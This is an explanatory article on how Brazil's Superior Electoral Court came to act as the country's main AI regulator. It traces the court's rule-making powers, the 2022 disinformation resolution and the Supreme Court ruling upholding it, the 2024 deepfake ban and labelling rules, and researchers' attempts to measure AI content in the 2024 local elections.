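# Brazil's Superior Electoral Court as the country's main AI regulator

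## How Brazil's electoral court makes and enforces rules

The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) is Brazil's highest electoral court. It organises national elections, writes the detailed rules for them and judges disputes about them. Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. The Senate passed a bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has not voted on it. The country's most detailed binding rules on AI-generated content are in the resolutions the TSE issues to carry out election law. These rules cover deepfakes of candidates, labels on campaign material made with AI and, since 2026, what chatbots may tell voters.

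In *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* (March 2026), Andressa Michelotti, a doctoral candidate in political science, and Tatiana Dourado, a professor of communication, wrote that the TSE "has become the de facto regulator of AI-related matters in Brazil", "with certain exceptions" that they did not list. They criticized this arrangement, arguing that the court's jurisdiction ends where elections end and its judges have limited technical expertise, making the model "reactive, episodic and case-specific".

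In The Dialogue's *Q&A with Natalia Paiva*, Paiva, a senior fellow at the Inter-American Dialogue, a think tank in Washington, credits the TSE with "a central regulatory role" and calls the Brazilian model "judicially led". Her account also includes the Supreme Court and regulatory authorities, and she does not call any single body the regulator. João Victor Archegas, a researcher at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, told Courthouse News for *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* that he sees the court as a regulator of digital platforms. Two years earlier, the legal scholar Lucas Conceição argued in Verfassungsblog's *Brazilian Judges Regulate Elections … and AI* (2024) that the court was expanding its own power while largely ignoring the companies that develop AI systems.

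How accurate each of these descriptions is depends on what the court may order, against whom it can enforce those orders and how quickly it can act. Brazilian law settled most of these questions before deepfakes existed.

### Why judges run the elections

Brazil held elections for more than a century before it had electoral courts. Under the Old Republic (1889–1930), voters had no secret ballot and municipalities organised the voting, which left room for coercion, bargaining and fraud, according to Arruda's *Os membros do Tribunal Superior de Justiça Eleitoral*. Legislators made the final decision on who took office, because a committee of the federal or state legislature verified the winners' credentials and could refuse to seat any of them. *Aspectos históricos da justiça eleitoral brasileira* (2014) records this practice under its popular name, the *degola*, or beheading.

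Getúlio Vargas came to power in the Revolution of 1930 promising to clean up elections. His government's Electoral Code of 24 February 1932 created a separate branch of the judiciary to run them. According to *O primeiro Código Eleitoral*, a note by the regional electoral court of Minas Gerais (TRE-MG), the new branch's judges took over the whole process, from registering voters to proclaiming the winners. Fernando Neisser, an election lawyer, gave Courthouse News the usual reason for choosing judges. The reformers thought the legislature was compromised because its members had a direct interest in the results, whereas judges do not stand for election and so looked more impartial.

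In *A criação da Justiça Eleitoral no Brasil e as eleições de 1933*, the historian Jaqueline Zulini argues that this story is too simple. Judges had been entering the electoral bureaucracy for decades, and from 1916 only judicial authorities tallied the votes at district level. Losing candidates responded by accusing "politicking judges" of favouring the government. The design of the new courts came largely from Uruguay, which had its own electoral court. Critics in the press estimated that about 80% of the 1931 draft was translated from Uruguayan law. The new courts were not independent at first. A revision of the draft let the government appoint three of the top court's eight members instead of two, and Vargas later settled important rules for the 1933 election by decree without consulting the court. Even so, the judges threw out results from polling stations in almost every state and annulled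 the entire election in Espírito Santo and Santa Catarina, where the secrecy of the vote had been violated.

Costa recounts in *Justiça Eleitoral e sua competência normativa* that the electoral courts entered the Constitution in 1934, disappeared in 1937 when Vargas's dictatorship suspended elections, and returned in 1945. As in 1932, they both administer elections and hear lawsuits about them, so no separate election commission is responsible for responding first to a new campaign technique.

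### Seven members with two-year terms

The TSE has seven members. Three come from the Supreme Court, Brazil's constitutional court, and two from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for ordinary federal law. The President of the Republic appoints the other two from six lawyers whom the Supreme Court nominates. According to *Structure*, the TSE's own description, members serve two-year terms, with at most two in a row, and a Supreme Court justice always presides over the TSE.

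Michelotti and Dourado object that the rules rest with a small group of judges who also sit on the Supreme Court. Only three of the TSE's seven judges do, but the Supreme Court also draws up the list of lawyers and supplies the TSE's president, so its influence is greater than three votes. TSE decisions are final with few exceptions, chiefly appeals to the Supreme Court on constitutional grounds. Conceição counts this overlap between the two courts among the system's weaknesses.

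Short terms keep any one group from becoming entrenched, but the judges who interpret a rule in October may not be the ones who wrote it in March. Cármen Lúcia was president when the seven judges listed in the court's official gazette voted on the 2026 resolutions (TSE, 2026). By then, Viva's *TSE terá como novo presidente ministro Nunes Marques* had reported that Nunes Marques would succeed her. Neisser concedes that the turnover makes the case law fluctuate, but thinks the benefits outweigh this.

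The TSE sits above 27 regional electoral courts, one for each state and one for the Federal District, which in turn sit above local electoral judges and boards. Few Brazilian regulators have offices in so many places. Article 21 of the Electoral Code, which the regional court of Ceará publishes with notes as TRE-CE's *Lei nº 4.737* (1965), requires all these bodies to carry out the TSE's instructions immediately. A TSE resolution therefore binds an electoral judge in a small Amazon town without any further step.

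### The power to write rules

The oldest basis for the resolutions is Article 23, IX of the same Code, which lets the TSE issue whatever instructions it considers suitable for carrying out the Code. Read alone, the article sets almost no limit on this power. Congress narrowed the power in 2021 by adding Article 23-A, which restricts it to matters that a law specifically authorises and forbids the court to regulate how parties organise themselves.

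The TSE's authority to regulate online campaigning comes from the Elections Law of 1997. Article 57-J instructs the court to regulate the law's chapter on internet campaigns according to the technological tools that exist at each election, so that the rules keep up with the technology. Neisser traces the court's wider authority over digital technology to a reform of 2009. According to the notes in TRE-CE's *Lei n.º 9.504/1997 (Lei das Eleições)* (1997), however, Congress wrote the core of the internet chapter in 2009 and added Article 57-J in 2017. Article 57-J does not mention AI, but it is the closest thing the TSE has to a mandate for AI rules.

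Under Article 105, the TSE may issue all the instructions needed to carry out the law by 5 March of an election year, after a public hearing with the political parties. The word "may" makes this a power, although people often describe it as a duty to legislate by that date. The date has force because, under a later paragraph, only resolutions published by then apply to the coming election. The TSE (2024) listed 5 March in its electoral calendar as the last day for issuing instructions on that year's municipal elections.

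In 2026 the court used almost all the time it had. It published draft changes in January, when a headline in Viva reported that it had only a month to debate the AI rules, and opened public hearings on 3 February. The members approved the AI rules unanimously on 2 March (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). One of the accompanying texts, TSE's *Resolução nº 23.756* (2026), appeared in the gazette of 3 March. Under this calendar, someone has to review the rules on a fixed date every two years, which few legislatures manage. It also means that a tool released in April of an election year is covered only by the wording that the judges chose in March. The court has not always accepted that constraint. In October 2022, days before a presidential run-off, it issued a new resolution against disinformation, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether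 the electoral court had the power to do so.

Under Article 105, the court's instructions may not restrict rights or set sanctions other than those in the law. Neisser reads this to mean that the court can add practical detail to a broad law but cannot create offences or punishments. *Poder regulamentar do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* gives the constitutional reason, which is that only the law can require anyone in Brazil to do or refrain from something, so a regulation can add detail to a statutory duty but cannot create a new one.

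It is unclear whether a ban on deepfakes details existing law or creates a new prohibition. The Elections Law gives the court some support. Article 57-H punishes anyone who falsely attributes online campaign material to another person. Article 57-B bars altering the content or reach of campaign advertising with digital tools that the platform itself does not supply. Article 54 forbids montage, computer graphics and special effects in parties' free television and radio airtime, so Congress has itself banned manipulated images in that part of the campaign. But none of these articles was written with generative AI in mind, and Article 54 covers only broadcasting. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, told Courthouse News that resolutions which merely detail existing law are "quite reasonable" but that AI in campaigns is "largely uncharted territory". Hers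 seems the fairer reading, since it is hard to say that Congress never authorised rules on new technology, given Article 57-J, or that it specifically authorised these, given Article 23-A.

The penalty for violating one of the court's resolutions has to come from a statute, and the statutes set their penalties before anyone could clone a candidate's voice on a phone.

### From complaint to lost mandate

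Most disputes about campaign material begin with an electoral complaint (*representação*), a fast lawsuit against irregular advertising. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.608* (2019) lays down the procedure. The court amended it in March 2026, but the Elections Law itself fixes the main deadlines. In the version that applied in 2024, a case over an online post goes through these steps:

1. A party, a federation or coalition of parties, a candidate or the electoral prosecution service files the complaint. Ordinary voters cannot. Complaints about a presidential race go to the TSE, those about other federal and state races to the regional courts, and those about municipal races to local judges. In general elections each of these higher courts appoints three auxiliary judges for the purpose. The complaint must give the address of the post and evidence of who published it, or else ask the judge to help identify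 an unknown author.

2. The judge may issue an urgent order before the other side has answered. An order to remove content must give the platform at least 24 hours, and it is void unless it contains the exact address of the post. The losing side has no immediate appeal and can only ask the judge to reconsider later in the case.

3. The accused has two days to present a defence, and the prosecution service then has one day to give an opinion.

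4. The judge decides within one day and may impose a fine.

5. The loser has one day to appeal and the winner one day to reply. The full court then has two days to rule.

From 15 August the deadlines run through weekends and holidays. Under these deadlines, a first ruling should take four or five days and an appeal about as long again. The official online campaign lasts about seven weeks before the first round, so a complaint can be decided and appealed before the vote. Content can be removed much sooner. Neisser estimates that electoral courts take down in one or two hours what ordinary courts might need a month to remove. This is a practitioner's impression, and the time is shorter than the 24 hours that the resolution guarantees to platforms, so it presumably describes companies that comply early or cases under special rules with shorter deadlines.

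The exact-address requirement becomes a bigger problem as AI use grows. A judge can quickly order the removal of one copy of a forged video, but under this procedure an order covers a copy at another address only if it lists that address too.

The Elections Law sets fines of R$5,000 to R$30,000 for most breaches of its internet chapter. For some breaches, such as unlawful paid promotion, the maximum is twice the sum spent, if that is more. Repeat offenders pay double. A candidate who benefits from someone else's post is fined only if the complainant proves that the candidate knew of it beforehand. These fines are a minor expense for a presidential campaign, and the order to remove the content usually hurts it more. As a heavier penalty, a judge can suspend access to all content on a service that breaks the rules, for up to 24 hours the first time and twice as long with each repetition.

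A candidate can sue separately for the right to reply to a falsehood, and the court must decide within 72 hours of the request. If the candidate wins, the offender must publish the reply in the same place and with the same paid promotion as the original.

Politicians fear the penalty from a different lawsuit, the abuse-of-power action (*ação de investigação judicial eleitoral*, or AIJE). Parties, coalitions, candidates and prosecutors can bring it against anyone who misuses economic power, public office or the media to benefit a campaign. On conviction, under Article 22 of the Ineligibility Law as reproduced by Juruá Docs, the candidate who benefited loses the registration to run or, after the vote, the diploma that confirms the win. Everyone who took part in the abuse becomes ineligible for elections in the following eight years. Under TRE-CE's *Lei Complementar nº 64/1990* (1990), the official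 text of the same law, the bar applies once a panel of judges has ruled, even if appeals are pending. In June 2023, the TSE used this action to bar former president Jair Bolsonaro from office for abuse of political power and misuse of the media during the 2022 campaign.

An abuse-of-power action requires evidence and witnesses, and the weekend deadlines do not apply to it. The Elections Law treats one year, including all appeals, as the reasonable maximum for any case that can lead to the loss of a mandate. The winner may therefore govern for months before losing office. The action is still a strong deterrent, because a campaign cannot write off the loss of office as an expense.

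Both lawsuits work best against people who want something from the court, especially a place on the ballot. Barcellos says the court may struggle to reach an account run from abroad but can still punish the party or candidate behind it. Enforcing the rules against companies is harder. Archegas thinks the real difficulty, getting foreign platforms to obey Brazilian rules, "has not even begun". The large social networks have signed memorandums with the court since 2018, and Neisser attributes much of the speed of content removals to that relationship. In March 2026 the court had no such arrangement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Neisser did not expect one in time for the October vote.

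## The 2022 order against election disinformation and the Supreme Court's approval

The TSE wrote Resolution 23.714 in October 2022, between the two rounds of a presidential election in which Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was challenging the incumbent, Jair Bolsonaro. It was meant to suppress false claims about how Brazil casts and counts votes. The resolution does not mention AI, but it led to a Supreme Court ruling on how far the TSE may regulate online content that Congress has not addressed. The TSE's later AI rules depend on the same power.

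### Two hours to remove a post

The TSE's seven members unanimously approved the resolution on 20 October, ten days before the run-off, and it took effect when the official gazette published it on 24 October. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.714* (2022) also includes the reasons of its drafter, Alexandre de Moraes, who was then the TSE's president and a Supreme Court justice. His staff had counted 1,671% more reports of disinformation forwarded to platforms than in the 2020 elections. About 47% of them dated from the twelve days after the first round, and the court was receiving an average of 506 reports a day. These numbers measure complaints rather than false posts, and a presidential race probably draws more complaints than the municipal elections of 2020 did. Still, the TSE could hardly have handled 500 reports a day as separate lawsuits.

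Article 2 prohibits publishing or sharing "facts known to be untrue or gravely decontextualised" that harm the integrity of the electoral process, including voting and counting. When the TSE finds such a post, it orders the platform to remove it immediately. Fines of R$100,000 to R$150,000 per hour begin two hours after notice, or one hour after notice in the period from two days before the vote to three days after it. Under the two-hour limit, leaving a post up for 24 hours after notice would cost the platform R$2.2 million to R$3.3 million.

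Until the resolution, Congresso em Foco reported, the TSE could order a removal only on request, even if it had already found the same content false in another case. Article 3 let the court's president extend a ruling of the full court to posts with identical content, without anyone filing a new case for each copy. The president still had to list the exact addresses of the posts in a new order, and each such order could bring a new fine on top of the original one. Moraes argued that, for consistency, a full-court ruling that content is unlawful should also cover the same content at another address.

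Under Article 4, the TSE could temporarily suspend the account of anyone who habitually published false or decontextualised information about the electoral process. Owners who then opened new accounts or switched to spare ones could be prosecuted for disobeying the electoral courts. Suspension is a heavier sanction than removing a single post, but its threshold is lower, because Article 4 does not require that the author knew the information was false or that the distortion was grave. Article 5 let the TSE's president suspend access to a whole platform that repeatedly ignored orders, for up to 24 hours the first time, doubling with each repetition.

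Article 6 banned paid election advertising online from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The resolution also repealed a 2021 rule that contained the same ban on falsehoods but had judges act at the request of the prosecution service. The repeal allowed the TSE to act on its own initiative.

### The Prosecutor General's challenge

Augusto Aras, the Prosecutor General, filed ADI 7261 with the Supreme Court on 21 October. It is a direct action of unconstitutionality, which asks the court to strike down a rule rather than settle a dispute about its use. In *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade com pedido de medida cautelar*, Aras (2022) accepted the aim of fighting disinformation but objected to the means.

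Much of the petition concerned the role of Congress. The Constitution reserves electoral law to the federal legislature, and Aras argued that the resolution broke every limit in Article 105 of the Elections Law: it came after the 5 March deadline, went beyond carrying out the law and added new sanctions. He said its fines were about 400% higher than the statutory fines for online breaches, but that figure compares only the two maximums, for a single hour of delay. He also anticipated the reply that Article 57-J tells the TSE to keep its rules up to date with technology, arguing that adapting rules to new tools did not include inventing prohibitions.

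On censorship, Aras distinguished removing a post from suspending an account. A suspension also blocks whatever the person would have published next, including professional, artistic or religious material that has nothing to do with the election. He also predicted that the fines and short deadline would lead platforms to remove lawful posts to be safe. He asked the court to interpret Article 2 so that it did not apply to opinions, and to strike down Article 4.

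He called Article 3 a "blank cheque" for the TSE's president, who could decide alone which posts counted as identical, with no appeal to the full court. Prosecutors had also lost their role in starting cases.

Some defenders of free expression took the other side. The group Artigo 19 Brasil signed Conectas' *Proteger a democracia brasileira exige combate assertivo à desinformação* (2022), a joint statement of 22 October that backed the TSE's effort and added that the public would be watching for errors and abuses.

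### The refusal in 2022 and the judgment in 2023

The case went to Justice Edson Fachin, who, Brasil de Fato noted, had presided over the TSE from February to August that year. Fachin refused to suspend the resolution and referred his decision to the full Supreme Court. Aras's office, the Procuradoria-Geral da República (2022), filed an urgent appeal. The justices considered the case in a special online session on 25 October and left the resolution in force for the run-off.

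In his vote for that session, Fachin (2022) relied heavily on timing. With the run-off days away, he wrote, the Supreme Court should defer to the TSE and even allow it some regulatory experimentation. False posts spread between discovery and removal, and he considered the potential damage to an election immeasurable. He saw no censorship, because the TSE would act only after publication and only during the election period. However, none of the resolution's nine articles sets an end date. In his view, the TSE president's power over copies merely sped up decisions in cases the full court had already examined. He added that judges could still consider whether a particular fine was proportionate.

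Part of this reasoning does not fit the resolution's text. Fachin found no conflict with the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, because the resolution controlled accounts and did not involve suspending providers or messaging services. But Article 5 of the resolution, which he quotes in full, allows platforms to be suspended. He repeated his argument in the final judgment, according to *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022* (2025), a case summary by Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression.

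The Supreme Court decided the merits in an online session from 8 to 18 December 2023. *A utilização de redes sociais e serviços de mensageria privada pelo populismo* (Arraes and Silva, 2026) reports a nine-to-one vote for the resolution, citing a 2024 book by Moraes. Global Freedom of Expression dates the decision to 19 December, the day after the session closed. Moraes, who had drafted the resolution at the TSE, voted at the Supreme Court to uphold it and described it as a tool of democratic self-defence.

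Fachin again wrote the leading opinion. He answered the argument that Congress should regulate the matter by saying that the bills on fake news were not yet law and that the TSE could not rely on future legislation to protect an election already under way. He based the TSE's authority on its constitutional duty to protect the "normality and legitimacy" of elections. That phrase comes from a paragraph of the Constitution on who may stand for office, so it supports the resolution's aim better than it supports any particular power in the resolution.

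The dissenter, André Mendonça, objected only to Articles 4 and 5, so all ten voting justices accepted the ban on falsehoods, the hourly fines and the extension to identical posts. Mendonça argued that courts should judge conduct rather than people, and that suspending an account or platform blocks all future speech to avoid a possible violation. He also warned that the TSE's discretion to define fake news, if taken to its limit, would make the bill on platforms then before Congress largely unnecessary.

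### Old bans or new duties?

Moraes described the resolution as a systematic arrangement of solutions that the law already supported. Aras held that it created prohibitions and penalties found in no statute. Article 2 cites the Electoral Code, in a phrase missing from the version that Aras quoted. A comparison with the statutes shows that neither description is accurate for every article.

| Resolution 23.714 | Closest statute | What the resolution added |
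|---|---|---|
| Ban on falsehoods about voting and counting | Electoral Code, Art. 323: false facts about parties or candidates | Falsehoods about the process itself |
| Fines of R$100,000–150,000 an hour | Elections Law, Arts. 57-B and 57-D: R$5,000–30,000 | An hourly rate, a higher scale and platforms as the target |
| Suspension of accounts | None that Moraes or Fachin cited | The whole power |
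| Suspension of platforms for up to 24 hours, then doubling | Elections Law: same maximum and same doubling | A new trigger, repeated disobedience of orders under the resolution |
| Ban on paid online advertising around the vote | Electoral Code, Art. 240: same hours, for broadcasting, rallies and public meetings | Paid advertising online |

Article 323 covers lies about parties and candidates, so it gives the ban little support against lies about voting machines, where the TSE most needed it. Moraes turned to Article 296, which punishes disorder that disrupts electoral work, and argued that lies about the electoral authorities cause "informational disorder". This stretches a 1965 criminal provision a long way. Fachin had a better precedent. Under the Ineligibility Law, the TSE had already removed a state legislator for false claims about the voting system, and the Supreme Court had upheld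 the decision. That law lets judges halt an abuse and punish those responsible, but it does not provide for hourly fines on platforms.

The fines are harder to classify than Aras suggested. Moraes called them coercive, meaning they pressure a company to obey an order rather than punish the original post. If he is right, they should not be compared with the statutory fines for unlawful posts. But the resolution fixed a minimum of R$100,000 an hour in advance for every case, and neither Moraes nor Fachin cited a law that sets such a minimum.

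The law is unclear on whether paid online advertising is allowed around the vote. A 2009 law exempts free online campaigning from the Electoral Code's ban on advertising in that period, which suggests that the ban covers paid campaigning. But the ban never listed the internet, and the Elections Law lets parties and candidates pay to promote posts. Aras concluded that the TSE had banned paid advertising that Congress allowed.

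On the text alone, Aras has the stronger case against account suspensions and hourly fines, but a weak one against suspending platforms. The Supreme Court did not decide the case that way. Fachin and Aras agreed that the Elections Law did not deal with fake news, but Fachin concluded that the TSE could therefore act, and Aras that only Congress could. Nonato, in *Fake News e TSE*, likewise explains the TSE's resolutions as a response to inaction by the legislature. That may be a good political defence, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the TSE was only applying existing law.

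Article 23-A of the Electoral Code, which requires specific authorisation, and the 5 March deadline also support Aras's reading. Fachin discussed neither in his October 2022 vote, and Global Freedom of Expression's summary of the final judgment reports no ruling on them.

### What the ruling means for AI rules

Several of the justices' conclusions apply to AI-generated content, although they were not ruling on it. The TSE may ban a category of harmful online content by resolution even if no statute describes it, and a ban on deepfakes is a rule of this kind. It may give platforms an hour or two to obey and fine them directly if they do not. It may also extend a ruling to copies without a new lawsuit, which is useful against a forged video that thousands of accounts repost. Bills pending in Congress do not prevent it from acting, and this applies to the unfinished AI bill too.

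The ruling gives less support to rules that do not depend on falsehood. Fachin defended the resolution on the ground that it covered only speech that gravely harms the election by being patently false and widely circulated. A duty to label AI-made material also covers a candidate's own advertisement, even when its message is accurate. In a later case about an unlabelled AI video, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral reasoned that unlabelled, realistic synthetic images of public figures move a dispute from protected political criticism to mandatory transparency. That justification has little in common with the one the Supreme Court approved in 2023, so a challenger could still argue that the label is a new duty that only Congress may impose.

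The resolution also did not define "identical content". This caused little difficulty with reposted files, but an AI generator can produce many versions of the same false speech with different words, voices or backgrounds. If the electoral court's president may treat them all as copies, Aras's worry about one person's discretion becomes more serious. If not, each version needs its own decision. Zimpel and Marques (2025) make a related criticism in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 7261*, arguing that the Supreme Court approved these powers without objective criteria for disinformation and weakened the right to be heard. The objection about the right to be heard is weaker for exact copies, whose content the full electoral court has already judged, than for new versions.

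Under the 2022 resolution, a platform was liable only if it disobeyed an order, as under the Marco Civil's rule on users' posts. The Supreme Court therefore did not need to decide in this case whether the TSE could require platforms to find and remove content without an order, or whether it could impose duties on a company whose chatbot generates answers rather than hosting posts.

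## The 2024 deepfake ban and its first test in local elections

In February 2024, two months after the Supreme Court upheld the order against disinformation, the TSE adopted its first detailed rules on AI in *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024). These rules amended the court's standing resolution on electoral advertising, number 23.610 of 2019, so later rulings cite the new articles under the older number. The TSE published the rules in the official gazette on 4 March, a day before the statutory deadline, and first applied them to that October's elections for mayors and councillors.

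The court added to these rules in a March 2026 resolution, which TSE's *Inteligência artificial e eleições* (2026) lists as the current one, and narrowed its definition of a deepfake in September 2026. The 2024 text governed the first elections held under the ban and the court case that followed in Fortaleza.

### What campaigns had to label

Article 9-B covers electoral advertising that uses AI to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. Whoever is responsible for the advertisement must state explicitly and prominently that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and name the technology used. An audio message must open with this notice. A still image needs a watermark and a mention in its audio description, and a video needs both the opening notice and the watermark. Printed material must carry the notice on every page or side that contains AI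 content.

The resolution defines synthetic content to include text but requires labels only for images and sounds, so a campaign could print a manifesto written by a chatbot without saying so.

Three uses are exempt from the notice requirement: improving the quality of an image or sound, producing logos and other graphic identity, and using customary campaign marketing techniques. The court's example of such a technique is a montage that makes candidates and supporters seem to pose for a single photograph. A council candidate can therefore appear beside the party's candidate for mayor on a leaflet without a notice, even if the two have never met.

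Campaigns may use chatbots and avatars to communicate with voters, for example to answer questions about a candidate's plans, if they disclose it. The bots may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. In 2024 these limits applied only to bots that campaigns used. In 2026 the court also began to regulate what general chatbots such as ChatGPT tell voters.

If a campaign omits the label or its bot impersonates someone, the platform must take down the content or service immediately, either on its own initiative or under a court order.

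The law researchers Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, doubt that labels will achieve much, because voters may ignore them as they ignore cookie notices, but they offer no data. They also point out that the resolution's definition of synthetic content includes anything "significantly modified" by digital technology, without explaining what counts as significant.

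### A ban that consent does not lift

Article 9-C opens with a ban on fabricated or manipulated content that spreads plainly untrue or decontextualised facts and could damage the balance or integrity of the election. The ban applies whether or not AI was used. Leite and Azeredo describe a case from Pranchita, in Paraná, where a party posted photographs of a 7 September parade with the party's logo and pictures of its candidates. The regional court found a violation because the posts implied that the people in the parade supported the party.

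The deepfake ban, in the article's first numbered paragraph, covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person and is used "to harm or to favour" a candidacy. It mentions neither falsehood nor potential damage, and it applies even if the person has given permission. A candidate therefore may not clone her own voice to greet voters by name, even if she wrote every word. Cármen Lúcia, the justice who drafted the resolution, called the ban "absolute" in the slides she showed the court, *Instruções para as Eleições 2024* (TSE, 2024).

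Under the resolution, a breach of either ban counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and leads to loss of the candidate's registration or mandate. It also triggers an inquiry under the Electoral Code's article on false facts in campaigns. Read literally, the rule could remove a mayor over one sentence in a cloned voice. But the TSE may not create sanctions by resolution, so the power to remove a mayor has to come from the Ineligibility Law and the slower abuse-of-power action. A group of electoral lawyers later proposed a new text that would require the facts to be grave, a condition the 2024 wording lacks.

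In ordinary cases, under Article 9-H, the author of a deepfake still faces the existing statutory fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 even after it is removed. The labeling requirement and the ban also apply to political content outside the campaign period.

### Platforms liable without a court order

Under the 2022 resolution, a platform had to pay only if it disobeyed an order. Article 9-E of the 2024 text makes platforms jointly liable, alongside whoever posted the material, if they fail to remove certain content and accounts "immediately" during the election period. The list covers:

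- anti-democratic acts that the Penal Code defines as crimes;
- falsehoods about the electoral process, including voting and counting;
- direct threats of violence against electoral staff, prosecutors or court buildings;
- hate speech;
- AI-made or manipulated content that lacks the required label.

The last item on the list does not match the deepfake ban. Article 9-C bars a campaign from using a cloned voice even if it is correctly labelled, but the list covers a labelled clone only if it falls under another heading. If a video has no label, the platform has to work out whether its author used AI.

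The Brazilian Report's *Is Brazil going too far to curb AI-generated disinformation?* pointed out that "immediately" has no clear starting point, since it could mean from publication, from when the platform detects the post or from a user's complaint. The article also argued that the rule clashes with the Marco Civil, which required a court order first. In Verfassungsblog, Conceição expected platforms to respond with automated filters that would remove some lawful speech and miss some unlawful speech. He also found it unclear whether the liability extended to companies that develop AI.

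Leite and Azeredo describe one way a candidate could exploit the rule. Someone posts a genuine old video in which the candidate defends a position he has since abandoned. The candidate reports it as an unlabelled AI fake, and the platform removes it to avoid liability without hearing from the person who posted it. They suggest giving users 12 or 24 hours to respond, except in evident cases such as incitement to violence. That would protect genuine recordings, but a forged video posted the day before the vote would then stay up for most of the time left before voting.

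Article 9-D adds preventive duties. Platforms must offer channels for complaints, publish the results of their measures against electoral falsehoods and, in election years, assess how their services affect the integrity of the election. They may not accept payment to promote such falsehoods, and the court can make them promote a correction to the same audience for free.

The resolution also partly settled which altered copies of a post count as "identical", a question left open in 2022. Under Article 9-F, local judges must follow the TSE's earlier decisions on substantially similar content, even if someone has edited it or changed the words to evade detection. But this applies only to falsehoods about the voting system, the electoral process or the electoral courts. If a forged video shows a candidate taking a bribe, altered versions of it still need separate decisions.

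### When AI needs no source footage

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when Reddit users swapped celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. The technique required existing footage. Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026), specialists in electoral law, argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the TSE wrote its rules for that technique, whereas current tools can produce a similar video from a written description. The TSE received their proposals before its February 2026 hearings.

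Their main criticism is that Articles 9-B and 9-C use the same verbs. A campaign may use AI to "create" or "replace" images if it labels the result, but may not "create" or "replace" a person's image if the result is a deepfake. The resolution offers no technical test for distinguishing the two, so each side in a lawsuit can pick the article that suits it. They cite Tabata Amaral's campaign for mayor of São Paulo. By their account, the campaign first used a deepfake, then replaced it with a version made using a different technique that the rules did not ban, and the complaint against it failed. They attribute the failure partly to poor work by the lawyers and the court, so the case is weaker evidence against the rule itself.

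The ban's wording is less tied to old technology than some suggest, because it covers content that is "generated or manipulated", which includes a video made without any footage. The larger problem is that the ban is too broad.

| Material in a campaign advertisement | Rule in the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Photograph with lighting corrected by AI | No label |
| AI-generated landscape in a video | Label |
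| AI-generated still picture of the candidate | Label, unless it spreads a harmful falsehood |
| The candidate's own cloned voice | Banned |
| AI-generated narrator who does not exist | Banned on a literal reading, as a "fictitious person" |
| Chatbot that explains the candidate's plans | Label, and no posing as the candidate |

A watermarked still image of a candidate embracing a famous singer could therefore be lawful, while a two-second video of the same scene would not be. The ban also covers uses that deceive nobody. Coura and colleagues give the examples of dubbing and avatars that make campaigns cheaper or more accessible.

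The draft articles would ban reusing existing material to simulate a real person's identity or voice, and would allow new creations, including fictitious narrators, with a permanent on-screen seal. Falsehoods would be illegal whatever tool produced them. This would remove the problem of the fictitious narrator, but the articles fail in the situation that prompted them because they prohibit simulating a person only when this is done by manipulating "pre-existing material". A user who types a politician's name into a video generator and uploads nothing can produce the politician's likeness without manipulating any material. The accompanying explanation rules out simulating a specific identity, but the draft articles do not include that condition. A test based on whether the result depicts an identifiable person would work better than one based on how the user made it.

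### What researchers found in the 2024 elections

Researchers had trouble finding AI content in the 2024 campaign, let alone measuring it. The TSE was organising elections in 5,569 municipalities, and no tool could collect AI-made posts automatically. In August, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. DFRLab and NetLab UFRJ's *The proliferation of deepfakes will be difficult to measure* (2024) reports problems gathering data and recognising synthetic content in tests of several search methods between June and August.

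*Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, by Ana Claudia Santano, reports on the observation mission of Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, the election-monitoring group she coordinates. Because of the restrictions at Meta, the study covered only short videos posted on TikTok between 4 September and 28 October. The team searched for terms such as "deepfakes" together with "election", followed 975 accounts of candidates, influencers and media outlets, and exchanged information with another monitoring project. It then used TrueMedia, a free detection tool, to estimate how likely each video was to involve AI.

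The final sample was 20 suspected videos. Most were humorous or satirical, and Santano found none with a wide enough impact to affect a race. She concluded that candidates had not used AI widely and that the results confirmed the resolution was initially effective.

The sample does not support that second conclusion. The study did not compare the election with one held without the rules, so it cannot show that the rules prevented anything. The search method also favoured harmless videos, because someone posting a joke may tag it "AI" but someone trying to deceive voters will not. The 20 videos show that AI-made satire circulated on TikTok, and that harmless-looking jokes can raise other legal problems. Some videos invented a romance between Amaral and Pablo Marçal, her rival in São Paulo, which Santano thought might count as the crime of gender-based political violence.

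The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched more widely. It monitored 290 public political WhatsApp groups and 815 official profiles of candidates and prospective candidates for mayor in state capitals, on X, Instagram, Facebook, Telegram and YouTube. DFRLab's *Brazil's electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) counts 78 cases of "confirmed or alleged" deepfakes between 1 May and 27 October. The total may therefore include genuine recordings that someone denounced as fake. It probably also misses many cases in private chats and in smaller towns, whose candidates the lab did not follow systematically.

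DFRLab's 78 cases and Santano's 20 are compatible, because the periods differ and DFRLab's list of monitored profiles did not include TikTok, the only platform Santano studied. Neither number can be used to estimate how common AI was in the campaign.

A third project, the observatory of AI in the elections, collected possible violations of the TSE's rules in an online repository. Rodrigues (2025) describes it as an initiative of the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil with the research group Aláfia Lab and the website desinformante. Such a repository can show what kinds of cases occur, but it contains only those that people notice and report. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 brazilian elections* (2024), which covers the first round, warns that a lack of detected cases does not mean campaigns did not use AI. They may have used it in ways that are not visible in the finished advertisement.

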